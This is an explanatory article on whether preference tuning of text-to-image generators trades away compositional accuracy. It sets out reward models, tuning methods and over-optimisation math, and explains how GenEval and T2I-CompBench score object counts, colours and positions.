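# Do preference-tuned image generators lose compositional accuracy? Reading the evidence from GenEval and similar benchmarks

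## What preference tuning rewards and what compositional accuracy means

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images. Many then add a second round of training, called preference tuning, so that the pictures score higher on human preference. The generator before preference tuning is called the base model. People may prefer a picture because it is beautiful, because it has no visible defects, or because it shows what they asked for.

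An image generator might produce two images for the prompt "a photo of three red cups left of a blue book". The first matches the prompt, but the lighting is flat and the table is dull. The second has soft morning light and a lovely glaze on the cups, but it shows four of them. Many people would call the second the better picture, though it would be useless to anyone who needed three cups. A generator that learns from thousands of such choices might get better at light and glaze and worse at drawing the right number of objects. People who work on these systems give three answers to whether this happens in practice.

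Some hold that preference tuning reduces compositional accuracy. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) argue that a generator trained on a preference reward alone improves on what the reward measures but gets worse at matching the prompt. Others think the loss comes only from over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a rising reward still improves what the reward is meant to measure. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) show over-optimised generators in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, but the fault they identify is excess detail and noise, not compositional errors such as a wrong count. Still others expect preference rewards to help, because people generally like pictures that match the prompt. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) take this view in *ReNO*, but they leave the generator's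 weights unchanged and search for a better starting point for each image, so their work is evidence about what the rewards favour and only indirectly about tuning.

### Compositional accuracy

Compositional accuracy is how often generated images show the objects, counts, positions and attributes that the prompt names. For the prompt "three red cups to the left of a blue book", object presence is the simplest requirement, met if the image contains cups and a book. Counting requires exactly three cups. Spatial position requires the cups to be on the left of the book from the viewer's perspective. Attribute binding requires each attribute, such as a colour, to appear on the object the prompt attaches it to, so an image of blue cups and a red book fails.

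An image can pass three of these and fail the fourth, as the attractive picture with four cups does. GenEval, the most common benchmark in this literature, checks all four with an object detector and a colour classifier.

The definition of compositional accuracy excludes beauty, realism, style and mood. It also excludes much of what researchers call prompt alignment or prompt following. For example, how well a picture matches "a melancholy harbour in fog" doesn't depend on the count or position of objects. A reported gain in alignment therefore may not be a gain in compositional accuracy.

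### How the generators make an image

Most of the generators in question start from random noise and remove it in steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, set out the version known as flow matching. During training the network receives real images with noise mixed in:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

Here x_0 is the image, x_1 is pure noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise). Given the mixture, t and the prompt, the network learns to predict x_1 − x_0, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new image, the program draws fresh noise at t = 1, moves a small way against the predicted direction, and repeats until t reaches 0. It needs many steps because many different images are compatible with the same noise and prompt, so the network can only predict an average over them and has to correct its prediction as the image becomes clearer. If the prediction were perfect,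 one step would be enough, since x_1 − (x_1 − x_0) = x_0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default in Liu and colleagues' set-up.

Diffusion models, an older and related kind, also learn to undo added noise, but the noise is mixed in differently. The starting noise matters a good deal in both kinds, and *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) shows that it strongly influences the picture's overall layout. Given the same prompt, one generator can draw three cups from one sample of noise and four from the next, so compositional accuracy is a rate over many images, and a single striking failure proves little.

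Five generators recur in the experiments. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD-1.5) and its larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), are diffusion models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-Medium) and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev use flow matching. DeepSeek's Janus-Pro builds an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence, rather than by removing noise. All five have public weights, which matters more to researchers than having the best generator available, because outsiders cannot tune a closed system and measure it before and after.

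### What each reward takes in

A reward model is a network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs one number meant to predict human preference. The dominant ones are PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. All three take both the image and the prompt, and were trained on human comparisons of images made from the same prompt. But the people and their instructions differed, so the three models would not all score the two pictures of cups the same way.

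PickScore comes from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*. They built a web application in which users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again. The training set holds 583,747 of these judgements from 4,375 users. To turn them into a reward, Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network that had learned which caption belongs to which image. CLIP condenses the prompt into one list of numbers and the image into another, and the score s is the inner product of the two lists, multiplied by a constant that the network also learns. For a pair of images the predicted chance that the user picks the first is

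e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2))

and training moves this figure towards what the user chose. The choice rested on the user's own sense of what mattered. Someone who really wanted three cups would presumably reject four, while someone after a pleasant kitchen scene might never count. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often prefers a more pleasing image than plain CLIP does, at times at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt.

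HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP, but Wu and colleagues hired their annotators, 50 to label and 7 to check, and gave them written guidance. The dataset has 798,090 choices, 645,090 of them for training. Annotators were to rank an image higher if it had better aesthetic appeal and fidelity, even if the other image fit the prompt better, and to use prompt match when the two looked about equally good. In one example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a picture with elf ears instead of horns ranks above a blurred and malformed one. Taken literally, this rule means that if a prompt asks for three cups, an attractive picture of four would beat a plain picture of three. However, in all the guidance's examples where looks override prompt match, the losing image has serious defects and isn't merely dull.

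For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate each image for alignment and fidelity and flag harmful content before ranking the images for a prompt from best to worst, which gave 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts. Their definition of alignment is close to compositional accuracy, since it covers objects, attributes and the relations between them. One of their examples of failure is a counting error, in which the image shows several girls but the prompt asks for "a little girl sitting in front of a sewing machine". The instructions rank fidelity and harmlessness above alignment in most cases, but they make an exception for an image that clearly matches the text better and is only slightly worse otherwise. The plain picture of three cups probably falls under that exception, so an annotator for ImageReward should choose it where an annotator for HPSv2 might not. ImageReward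 also uses a different network, built on BLIP, another image-and-text model. It lets the features of the prompt and the image interact before it computes the score, whereas PickScore and HPSv2 summarize the prompt and the image separately and then compare the summaries.

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, trained its aesthetic predictor on people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image. The predictor's only input is CLIP's summary of the image, so changing "three" to "four" in the prompt doesn't change a given picture's score. Any effect that training on this score has on compositional accuracy is therefore a side effect.

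The predictor is also biased toward certain subjects and styles. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used it to score a large collection of mostly modern art. Of 4,602 cityscapes, 539 reached 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. They trace such biases to the raters, who were mainly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with this predictor, so a base model can have some of the same bias before any preference tuning begins.

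The aesthetic predictor offers a rough test of how much human preference depends on looks alone, because it scores images without using the prompt. On the HPSv2 test set, Wu and colleagues found that it predicted people's choices correctly 76.8% of the time, compared with 65.1% for plain CLIP, which measures the match between image and text, and 83.3% for HPSv2 itself. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, Kirstain and colleagues got 56.8% for the aesthetic predictor, no better than random guessing under their scoring of ties, compared with 60.8% for plain CLIP and 70.5% for PickScore. Looks, at least as this predictor measures them, therefore explain many of the choices in the first dataset and almost none in the second. Part of the gap probably comes from the images. The HPSv2 test set compares nine generators of very uneven quality, so an aesthetic score can predict many choices by identifying images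 from the weak ones, while the Pick-a-Pic images come from a handful of Stable Diffusion models and their relatives. Saying that a generator was tuned "on human preference" therefore leaves open what mix of looks and other qualities its training rewarded.

### Two ways to tune

Learning from preference pairs needs no separate reward model. Diffusion-DPO, the standard method, adapts direct preference optimisation from language models. It takes a prompt with one preferred and one rejected image, adds noise to both, and compares how well the tuned generator and a frozen copy of the base model remove it. Training pushes the tuned generator to improve on the frozen copy more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. The label records only which image was preferred, so if annotators chose an image of four cups for its lighting, the update favours both the lighting and the fourth cup.

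The other family optimises a reward model on images that the generator makes during training. Flow-GRPO does this by reinforcement learning. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores each. The method then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the highest-scoring image more likely and the steps that led to the lowest-scoring one less likely. This requires randomness in the steps, but a flow model normally has none after the initial noise. Liu and colleagues therefore add randomness at each step, while leaving the overall distribution of images unchanged at every noise level. They also use a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's output distribution moves away from the base model's. DanceGRPO is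 a similar method, and Hong and colleagues list CLIP and HPSv2.1, a later release of HPSv2, as its rewards.

ReFL and DRaFT train the generator using the gradient of a reward model. Because the reward model is a neural network, a program can compute how the image would need to change to raise the score, and use that to update the generator's weights. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced together with ImageReward, does this at one randomly chosen step between steps 30 and 40 of a 40-step sampling process. Before step 30, ImageReward's scores for the unfinished image did not reliably predict the quality of the final one. DRaFT sends the gradient back through the sampling process.

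Zhang and colleagues note that the gradient methods need a lot of memory and work only with differentiable rewards. A count of cups is not differentiable because it jumps from three to four, with no slope in between for training to follow. Reinforcement learning needs only the final number, so it can train on a detector's count as easily as on PickScore.

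## Why a reward for the whole image can raise composition first and lower it later

Preference tuning combines many choices between whole images, so its effect on composition depends on how often the preferred image is also the correct one. That frequency can change during training, because tuning changes which images the generator makes.

### One label for two whole images

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two options. It assumes that every image has a hidden reward r for a given prompt, and that the chance of a person preferring image A to image B is

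P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two images have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The chance for the higher-reward image is 73% with a lead of 1 and 88% with a lead of 2. PickScore's formula for a pair of images is equivalent to this one.

Diffusion-DPO fits this model to people's choices. Ideally it would compare how probable each image is under the tuned generator and under the frozen base model. But a diffusion model can reach the same image by an enormous number of denoising paths, and no program can add them all up. That is why the method compares how well the two networks remove added noise. Its measure is the squared error e in the predicted noise at every location s and denoising step t. For an image x, the tuned generator's improvement on the base model at step t is

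g(x, t) = average over s of [e_base(x, s, t) − e_tuned(x, s, t)]

and the loss, in a simplified form of the notation that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *ToPO*, is

L = −E[ log σ( β · (g(x⁺, t) − g(x⁻, t)) ) ]

Here x⁺ is the preferred image, x⁻ is the rejected one, and E is an average over pairs, steps and noise samples. The constant β controls how far the tuned generator moves from the base model. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to fit the preference label.

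In this loss, the label only determines which image is x⁺, and every location then has the same weight. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed grid, 64 by 64 for SD-1.5 and 128 by 128 for SDXL, so one label covers 4,096 or 16,384 locations. If an extra cup takes up a twentieth of the picture, it gets a twentieth of the weight, even if it was the only reason the image lost.

The label also covers every denoising step. Diffusion and flow models form the outline of an image before its details and textures, as *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains, so the model mostly fixes the number and position of the cups early and adds the glaze late. Diffusion-DPO applies the same label at both stages. Some versions, including one in the textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), give different steps different weights. But those weights are the same for every pair, so they can't reflect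 why a particular image won. Xu and Li's group propose weights that differ from pair to pair, which are covered below with the results on preference pairs.

Spreading the label evenly makes learning slow and noisy, but it doesn't by itself push a generator toward wrong counts. Over many pairs, a feature unrelated to people's choices will appear about as often in the winners as in the losers, so its effects will roughly cancel. Composition gets steadily worse only if wrong counts occur together with something that people like.

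The loss can also harm the generator for a reason that has little to do with people's taste. It depends only on the gap between how well the generator does on the two images, so training can lower it by making the generator worse at both, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) reports that training too strongly against the rejected image can make the generator worse at the preferred one. A generator could therefore lose compositional accuracy under Diffusion-DPO even if every annotator had counted the objects carefully.

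### Labels that mix layout with beauty

*Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (Liang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that public preference labels mix opinions on layout and beauty. Its example is a pair of images for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred image has both animals in the right arrangement but poorer details, such as the cat's leg merging into the dog's body. Diffusion-DPO would treat this image as better at every denoising step, including the late ones where the details went wrong.

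In this example the label favours composition at the expense of finish, the reverse of the case of the attractive picture with four cups. Liang and colleagues were trying to make images more beautiful, so for them the layout was the distraction. Mixed labels can evidently favour either composition or finish. How often they favour each is unknown, because Liang and colleagues found the disagreements by inspecting images by hand and say the rate is hard to measure.

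Their method, SPO, avoids the problem by comparing images that share a layout. At each of the later denoising steps, it makes several slightly different continuations of one half-finished image, and a preference model chooses the best and the worst. The continuations differ mainly in fine detail, so training affects mainly fine detail. But the comparisons contain little information about layout, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that SPO does little to improve the match between image and text.

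### What over-optimisation means

The idea of over-optimisation comes from work on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave it its usual form in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They distinguish a proxy reward, which training maximises, from a true reward, which the developers care about. Because human judgements are expensive to collect in bulk, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

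The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with simple curves in d, the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. When they sampled n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed

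d · (a − b · d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = a / (2b). They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem.

The formal version needs an objective. Let R be the proxy reward, π_base the base model's distribution of images for one prompt, and π the tuned model's. KL-regularised training looks for the π that maximises

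E_π[R] − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The number λ is the strength of optimisation. The larger it is, the smaller the penalty for moving away from the base model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which further training raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) set a different threshold in *Correlated Proxies*. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base model's outputs, since otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. They count optimisation as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than the base model's. A generator whose true reward has passed its peak but is still above its starting value can therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

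An image generator's composition can also get worse because human preference, which a reward such as PickScore is meant to predict, is not the same as compositional accuracy. If people prefer four beautiful cups to three plain ones even when the prompt asks for three, training on a perfect model of their preferences will push the generator towards drawing four. This isn't over-optimisation, because people do prefer the resulting images. A better reward model would fix errors in predicting people's choices, but it wouldn't fix this problem.

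### When correctness rises and when it falls

The objective above has an exact solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work through it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which is about language models that agree with users' false beliefs. Nothing in the algebra depends on the output being text, and He, Ye and colleagues (2025) use the same solution for image generators in *GARDO*. The best distribution is

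π_λ(x) = π_base(x) · e^(λR(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this into the objective, which then becomes

(1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π equals π_λ. This kind of tuning reweights the images the base model already makes. If one image scores 1 point higher than another, its share relative to the other's grows by a factor of e^λ.

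Now let C be 1 for an image that meets every compositional requirement of the prompt and 0 for any other image. The share of correct images after tuning is

E_λ[C] = Σ π_base · C · e^(λR) / Σ π_base · e^(λR)

Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of R in the numerator and in the denominator. The quotient rule then gives

dE_λ[C]/dλ = E_λ[C · R] − E_λ[C] · E_λ[R] = Cov_λ(R, C)

Correctness therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and correctness. Since C is either 0 or 1, the covariance can also be written as

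p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀)

where p is the share of correct images, m₁ is their average reward, and m₀ is the average reward of the incorrect ones. Stronger tuning helps composition as long as correct images score higher on average than incorrect ones, and it hurts once they score lower.

The averages are taken over the images that the generator makes at that strength of tuning. The same reward model can therefore score correct images higher among the base model's outputs but incorrect ones higher among the tuned model's outputs, so compositional accuracy can rise at first and fall later.

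Applying the same derivation to the reward gives Cov_λ(R, R), the variance of R, which is never negative. The average reward therefore keeps rising throughout, so the reward curve cannot be used to tell when correctness starts to fall.

An invented example shows how accuracy can rise and then fall. Suppose that for some prompt, 50% of the base model's images are wrong and plain, with reward 0; 45% are correct, with reward 1; and 5% are wrong but striking, with reward 2. With these rewards, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people choose a correct image over a wrong and plain one 73% of the time, and a striking wrong image over a correct one also 73% of the time. The table gives the shares after tuning, rounded to two decimals.

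| λ | Wrong and plain | Correct | Wrong but striking | Mean reward, all images | Mean reward, incorrect images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.34 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.66 | 1.95 |

At first, almost all the incorrect images are plain ones with low scores. Tuning removes them, and correct images take most of their place. The share of striking incorrect images grows proportionally faster than the share of correct ones from the start, but they are so rare that this has little effect on accuracy at first. By λ = 2, they make up most of the remaining errors, and the average incorrect image scores 1.69, compared with 1 for a correct image. More tuning therefore replaces correct images with striking incorrect ones.

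Correctness peaks at about 0.59 when λ is 1.15, where the two kinds of wrong image are equally common, and falls back to the base model's 0.45 when λ is 2.30. Between these two values, raising λ lowers correctness, but the generator is still better than the base model. Anyone who compared only the base model with a finished model at λ = 2 would report an improvement from 0.45 to 0.51 and wouldn't know that an earlier version had done better.

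Shapira and colleagues give an example of the same pattern, in which a few responses with very high rewards reverse the direction of the change as optimisation gets stronger. The published training runs of image generators discussed below show whether real rewards behave this way.

### What the rise and fall depend on

In the example, correctness eventually falls only because the striking wrong images have the highest reward. If they scored 1 instead of 2, the same as the correct images, correctness would rise steadily towards 0.90, so the covariance formula doesn't imply that composition must eventually suffer.

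The kind of mistakes the reward model makes also matters. If the reward is correctness plus random error unrelated to whether an image is correct, the errors waste some of the optimisation, but the covariance between reward and correctness stays positive and correctness never falls. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) makes a related argument about language models, that over-optimisation shouldn't occur if a proxy's errors are independent of true quality and extreme errors are rare enough. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw therefore probably came from errors that depended on quality. For image generators, this means a reward model that miscounts at random is less of a danger to composition than one that consistently overlooks a fourth cup when the image is well lit.

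The result depends just as much on the base model. If the three rewards stay the same but 5% of the base model's images are wrong and plain and 50% are wrong but striking, correctness falls from the outset, dropping from 0.45 to 0.25 at λ = 1. A reward that would improve a weaker generator's accuracy may therefore reduce the accuracy of one that already makes striking images.

The example also leaves out images that are both correct and striking, which real generators certainly make. Suppose these make up 1% of the base model's images and have a reward of 3, while correct but plain images make up 44% instead of 45%. As λ goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, correctness then goes from 0.45 to 0.62, 0.69 and 0.81, so it keeps rising instead of falling late. People who expect preference rewards to help composition have roughly this case in mind, and the algebra supports their expectation if the highest-scoring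 images are also correct.

The effect also depends on the prompt. Weak tuning will hardly change results on prompts where the base model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because the factor p · (1 − p) is small there. A benchmark also averages over many prompts, so a gain on colours can hide a loss on counting. The sign of the effect and the turning point have to be measured for each combination of reward, base model and prompts.

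Real training only approximates the ideal solution. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that simply adding a KL term when tuning a diffusion or flow model does not produce π_λ exactly, because the result contains an extra factor that depends on the starting noise. The starting noise strongly influences layout, so the formula may be least accurate for the features that compositional accuracy measures. It is more reliable for the direction of change than for its size.

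More preference data should delay over-optimisation, but perhaps not by much. Aouad and colleagues find, in theory and in experiments on language models, that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Five times as much data would then permit only about 1.6 more units of divergence. The extra data protects only against errors in predicting what people prefer, so it won't help if people prefer a striking image that doesn't match the prompt.

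There is some direct evidence that the qualities people want from an image can conflict during tuning. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that several rewards can often improve together while the images are poor, but that close to the best achievable images, raising one tends to lower another. They tuned a generator only on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its text. After 200 steps, the CLIP score was up 3.4% and two scores for human preference had barely moved. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3% and the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. This experiment shows that text match can rise while preference falls, but it doesn't test whether tuning for preference lowers compositional accuracy. CLIP is also a crude measure of composition, so the results don't show how a preference reward would affect object counts.

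### Rewards that ignore the prompt

A reward model that takes the prompt as an input can in principle penalise a wrong count. How reliably it does so depends on its training data and on how well its network can count. The aesthetic score can't penalise a wrong count because it ignores the prompt.

If an image with three cups and an image with four have the same aesthetic score, the formula implies that tuning multiplies their shares by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the base model. Tuning for beauty affects correctness only where the two are correlated. If uncluttered pictures tend to be both prettier and easier to get right, tuning will improve composition as a side effect. If the aesthetic predictor prefers rich, crowded scenes, tuning will probably make counting worse.

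Training on an aesthetic score can also raise accuracy on one prompt and lower it on another. If pictures with four cups usually look better than pictures with three, training will push the generator towards four cups whatever number the prompt gives. Accuracy will then rise for "four red cups" and fall for "three red cups".

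## How GenEval and similar benchmarks score an image

Measuring how tuning affects compositional accuracy requires checking thousands of images, generated before and after tuning, against their prompts. Human checking is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use software. Benchmarks differ in what the software looks for and in how much credit a partly correct image gets. If a prompt asks for three cups and the image shows four, the image can lose its whole score on one benchmark and a sixth of it on another.

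### GenEval's prompts

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) created GenEval's 553 prompts in six categories by filling short templates with randomly chosen words. The examples below fill the same templates with cups and a book.

| Category | Prompts | Example | An image passes if it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a cup | a cup |
| Two object | 99 | a photo of a cup and a book | both objects |
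| Counting | 80 | a photo of three cups | exactly three cups |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red cup | a red cup |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a cup left of a book | both objects, with the cup on the left |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red cup and a blue book | both objects, each in its own colour |

The object names are the 80 categories of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs used to train most object detectors. Counts range from two to four, and there are ten colours and four positions (left, right, above and below). Ghosh and colleagues left out grey because grey objects are hard to tell from black or white ones.

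No GenEval prompt combines a count with a position or with two colours. A generator might therefore do well in all six categories and still fail on a prompt such as "three red cups to the left of a blue book".

### From an image to a pass or a fail

The generator makes four images for each prompt, 2,212 in all. An object detector called Mask2Former then gives each object it finds a name, a box around the object, a mask marking the object's pixels, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

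GenEval normally keeps every object that its detector finds with a confidence above 0.3. This works badly for counting, because the detector tends to produce extra low-confidence boxes when an image contains several objects of the same kind. Ghosh and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to 0.9 for the counting category only. Agreement with people on counting rose from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

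For position, GenEval compares the centres of the two boxes. If object A is centred at x_A and its box has width w_A, and likewise for B, then B counts as being to the right of A when

x_B > x_A + 0.1 · (w_A + w_B)

If a cup is 100 pixels wide and centred at 200, and the book is 200 pixels wide, the book's centre has to lie beyond 230 to count as right of the cup. Ghosh and colleagues added this margin because people don't see two merged or heavily overlapping objects as side by side. The vertical rule works the same way but uses heights instead of widths. The horizontal and vertical tests are separate, so a book that is down and to the right of the cup satisfies both "right of" and "below".

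For colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the object's mask grey. CLIP then compares the result with descriptions such as "a photo of a red cup", one set for each of ten colours, and the program assigns the object the colour that matches best. For attribute binding, where a second object of another colour is nearby, cropping and painting raised agreement with people's judgements from a kappa of 0.01 to 0.49.

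An image scores 1 if it meets every requirement of its category and 0 otherwise. For the prompt "a photo of a red cup and a blue book", the detector might find a cup with confidence 0.88, a book with 0.64 and a dining table with 0.71. The table doesn't affect the score because the prompt doesn't mention one. If CLIP matches the cup to red and the book to blue, the image scores 1. If CLIP matches the book to purple instead, the image scores 0, with no partial credit for the two objects or the red cup.

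The image would still score 1 if it contained a second red cup. GenEval sets an upper limit on the number of objects only in its counting category. Ghosh and colleagues note that an image of three books and two laptops passes "a photo of a book and a laptop".

Counting is scored more strictly. For "a photo of three cups", an image scores 1 if the detector finds three cups with confidences of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93. If it also finds a fourth cup at the back of the table with confidence 0.92, the score drops to 0. If the confidence for the fourth cup were only 0.85, it would fall below the threshold and the program would ignore that cup, so an image with four cups would pass. The threshold can also fail a correct image if one of its three cups is partly hidden and the detector is less confident about it.

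If preference tuning makes scenes fuller, then, GenEval can register the extra objects directly only in the 320 counting images.

The program averages the scores within each category and then averages the six results. IF-XL, a generator from the research group DeepFloyd, scored 0.97, 0.74, 0.66, 0.81, 0.13 and 0.35 in the order of the table, which gives 3.66 / 6 = 0.61. Equal weighting gives single-object prompts such as "a photo of a cup" as much influence as the much harder position prompts. SD-1.5 already scored 0.97 on single objects, so a sixth of the overall score has had almost no room to rise for years. Because of the equal weighting, a loss of 6 percentage points on counting alone lowers the overall score by just 1 point, no more than Ghosh and colleagues saw from changing the random seed. Checking for a loss of compositional accuracy therefore requires the category scores as well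 as the overall one.

### The original check against people

Ghosh and colleagues tested their program on 1,200 images. A third came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third from IF-XL, and a third were existing images that CLIP retrieved from a LAION dataset. Five crowdworkers annotated each image, for a total of 6,000 annotations. The workers listed the objects they saw, counted the ones named in the prompt, and reported their colours and relative positions.

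GenEval's verdicts on whether an image was correct matched the annotators' 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched their verdict 91% of the time. The comparison method, CLIPScore, uses CLIP alone to measure how well an image matches its prompt. With a pass mark tuned for each category, it reached 80% agreement with the annotators on all images and 87% on the unanimous ones.

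The results behind the averages varied by task. On position, GenEval's judgments matched the annotators' slightly more often than the annotators' matched each other's, 82% against 80%. On counting, GenEval matched the annotators 82% of the time, while they matched each other 90% of the time, so the detector was clearly worse at counting than a person.

Raw agreement also makes an automatic judge look better than it is on easy prompts. Nearly all the single-object images were correct, so a program that marked every image correct would have agreed with people almost every time. GenEval's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about zero in that category.

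GenEval also gave lower average scores than the annotators did, 0.50 versus 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.61 versus 0.72 for IF-XL. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the annotators saw images for only 100 of them. But Ghosh and colleagues also found faults in the program. The mask of an object with holes can include background, which causes errors in the colour classification. Overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into one box, and the detector has trouble with clip art because it was trained on photographs. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer generators and found much larger gaps.

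### T2I-CompBench

T2I-CompBench is the other older benchmark that often appears in this literature. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) expands it to eight categories with 300 test prompts each, and the generator makes ten images per prompt. The original had no category for counting or for positions in depth, so a paper that reports plain T2I-CompBench scores may not have tested counting.

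Each type of requirement has its own scoring rule.

- **Colour, shape and texture.** BLIP, the image-and-text model that ImageReward also builds on, answers a separate question about each object, such as "a green bench?" and "a red car?". The score is the product of the probabilities it gives to "yes". With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the image gets 0.72.
- **Counting.** A detector called UniDet looks for each of the n kinds of object in the prompt. An image earns 1/(2n) for each kind that is present and another 1/(2n) for each kind with the right count.
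- **Position in the picture.** UniDet's boxes must overlap by less than a set amount, and for "left of" the horizontal distance between their centres must be greater than the vertical distance.
- **Position in depth.** For "in front of" and "behind", the program adds an estimate of how far away each object is.
- **Other relations.** For prompts such as "a person holding a cup", the score is CLIPScore. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4V, a multimodal language model, agreed better with people here.
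- **Complex prompts.** The score is the average of the BLIP, UniDet and CLIP scores.

An image of four cups therefore scores 0.5 for the prompt "three cups", whereas GenEval would give it 0. For "one pear and three knives", an image with one pear and four knives scores 0.75.

The two benchmarks can also give different results for the same spatial relation. If the book's centre is 100 pixels to the right of the cup's centre and 150 pixels below it, the cup counts as left of the book under GenEval's rule, given the box sizes used earlier, but not under T2I-CompBench's, because the vertical distance is greater than the horizontal one.

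An average over T2I-CompBench's categories is hard to interpret because their scores are spread over different ranges. SDXL scored 0.59 on colour, 0.21 on position in the picture, 0.50 on counting and 0.31 on other relations. People rated generators highest in this last category, but its scores are low because they come from CLIPScore, which uses a narrow part of its range. Six generators scored between 0.298 and 0.319 on it, while people's ratings of the same generators ran from 0.81 to 0.99. A change of 0.01 is therefore large in that category but trivial in colour. None of these scores is a share of correct images, so their average also can't be compared with a GenEval score.

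The automatic scores also match human ratings more closely in some categories than in others. Huang and colleagues compared the scores with crowdworkers' ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.80 for colour, 0.53 for counting and 0.38 for shape. A drop in the colour score is therefore better evidence of a real loss than a drop in the shape score.

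T2I-CompBench reports an experiment in which a generator was trained using the models that score it. Stable Diffusion 2's colour score rose from 0.51 to 0.66 after fine-tuning on images that the benchmark's scoring models had rated highly. When different models were used to select the training images, the score rose to 0.64, and people rated the two tuned generators almost equally, at about 0.83 each. Most of the gain was evidently real, though a little of it may have come from fitting the scoring models. Preference rewards and benchmarks overlap in a similar way. PickScore, HPSv2 and GenEval's colour classifier all use CLIP, while ImageReward and T2I-CompBench both use BLIP, so a reward and a benchmark may share some errors.

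### Judges that answer questions

CLIPScore measures composition poorly, partly because CLIP treats a prompt much like an unordered bag of words, as *GenAI-Bench* (2024) explains. CLIP therefore has trouble telling "a red cup and a blue book" from "a blue cup and a red book". Object detectors avoid this problem, but they can recognize only a fixed list of objects. Newer benchmarks mostly use visual question answering (VQA) instead, in which a model answers a question about an image in words.

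TIFA uses a language model to turn the prompt into questions with known answers, such as "How many cups are there?" with the answer "three". A VQA model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of its answers that match the known ones. Suppose the running example, "three red cups to the left of a blue book", produces six questions, covering the count, the two objects, the two colours and the position. An image with four cups but no other mistake gets 5/6, or 0.83.

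Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) also scores an image by the share of correct answers, but it derives its questions from a graph of the prompt's contents.

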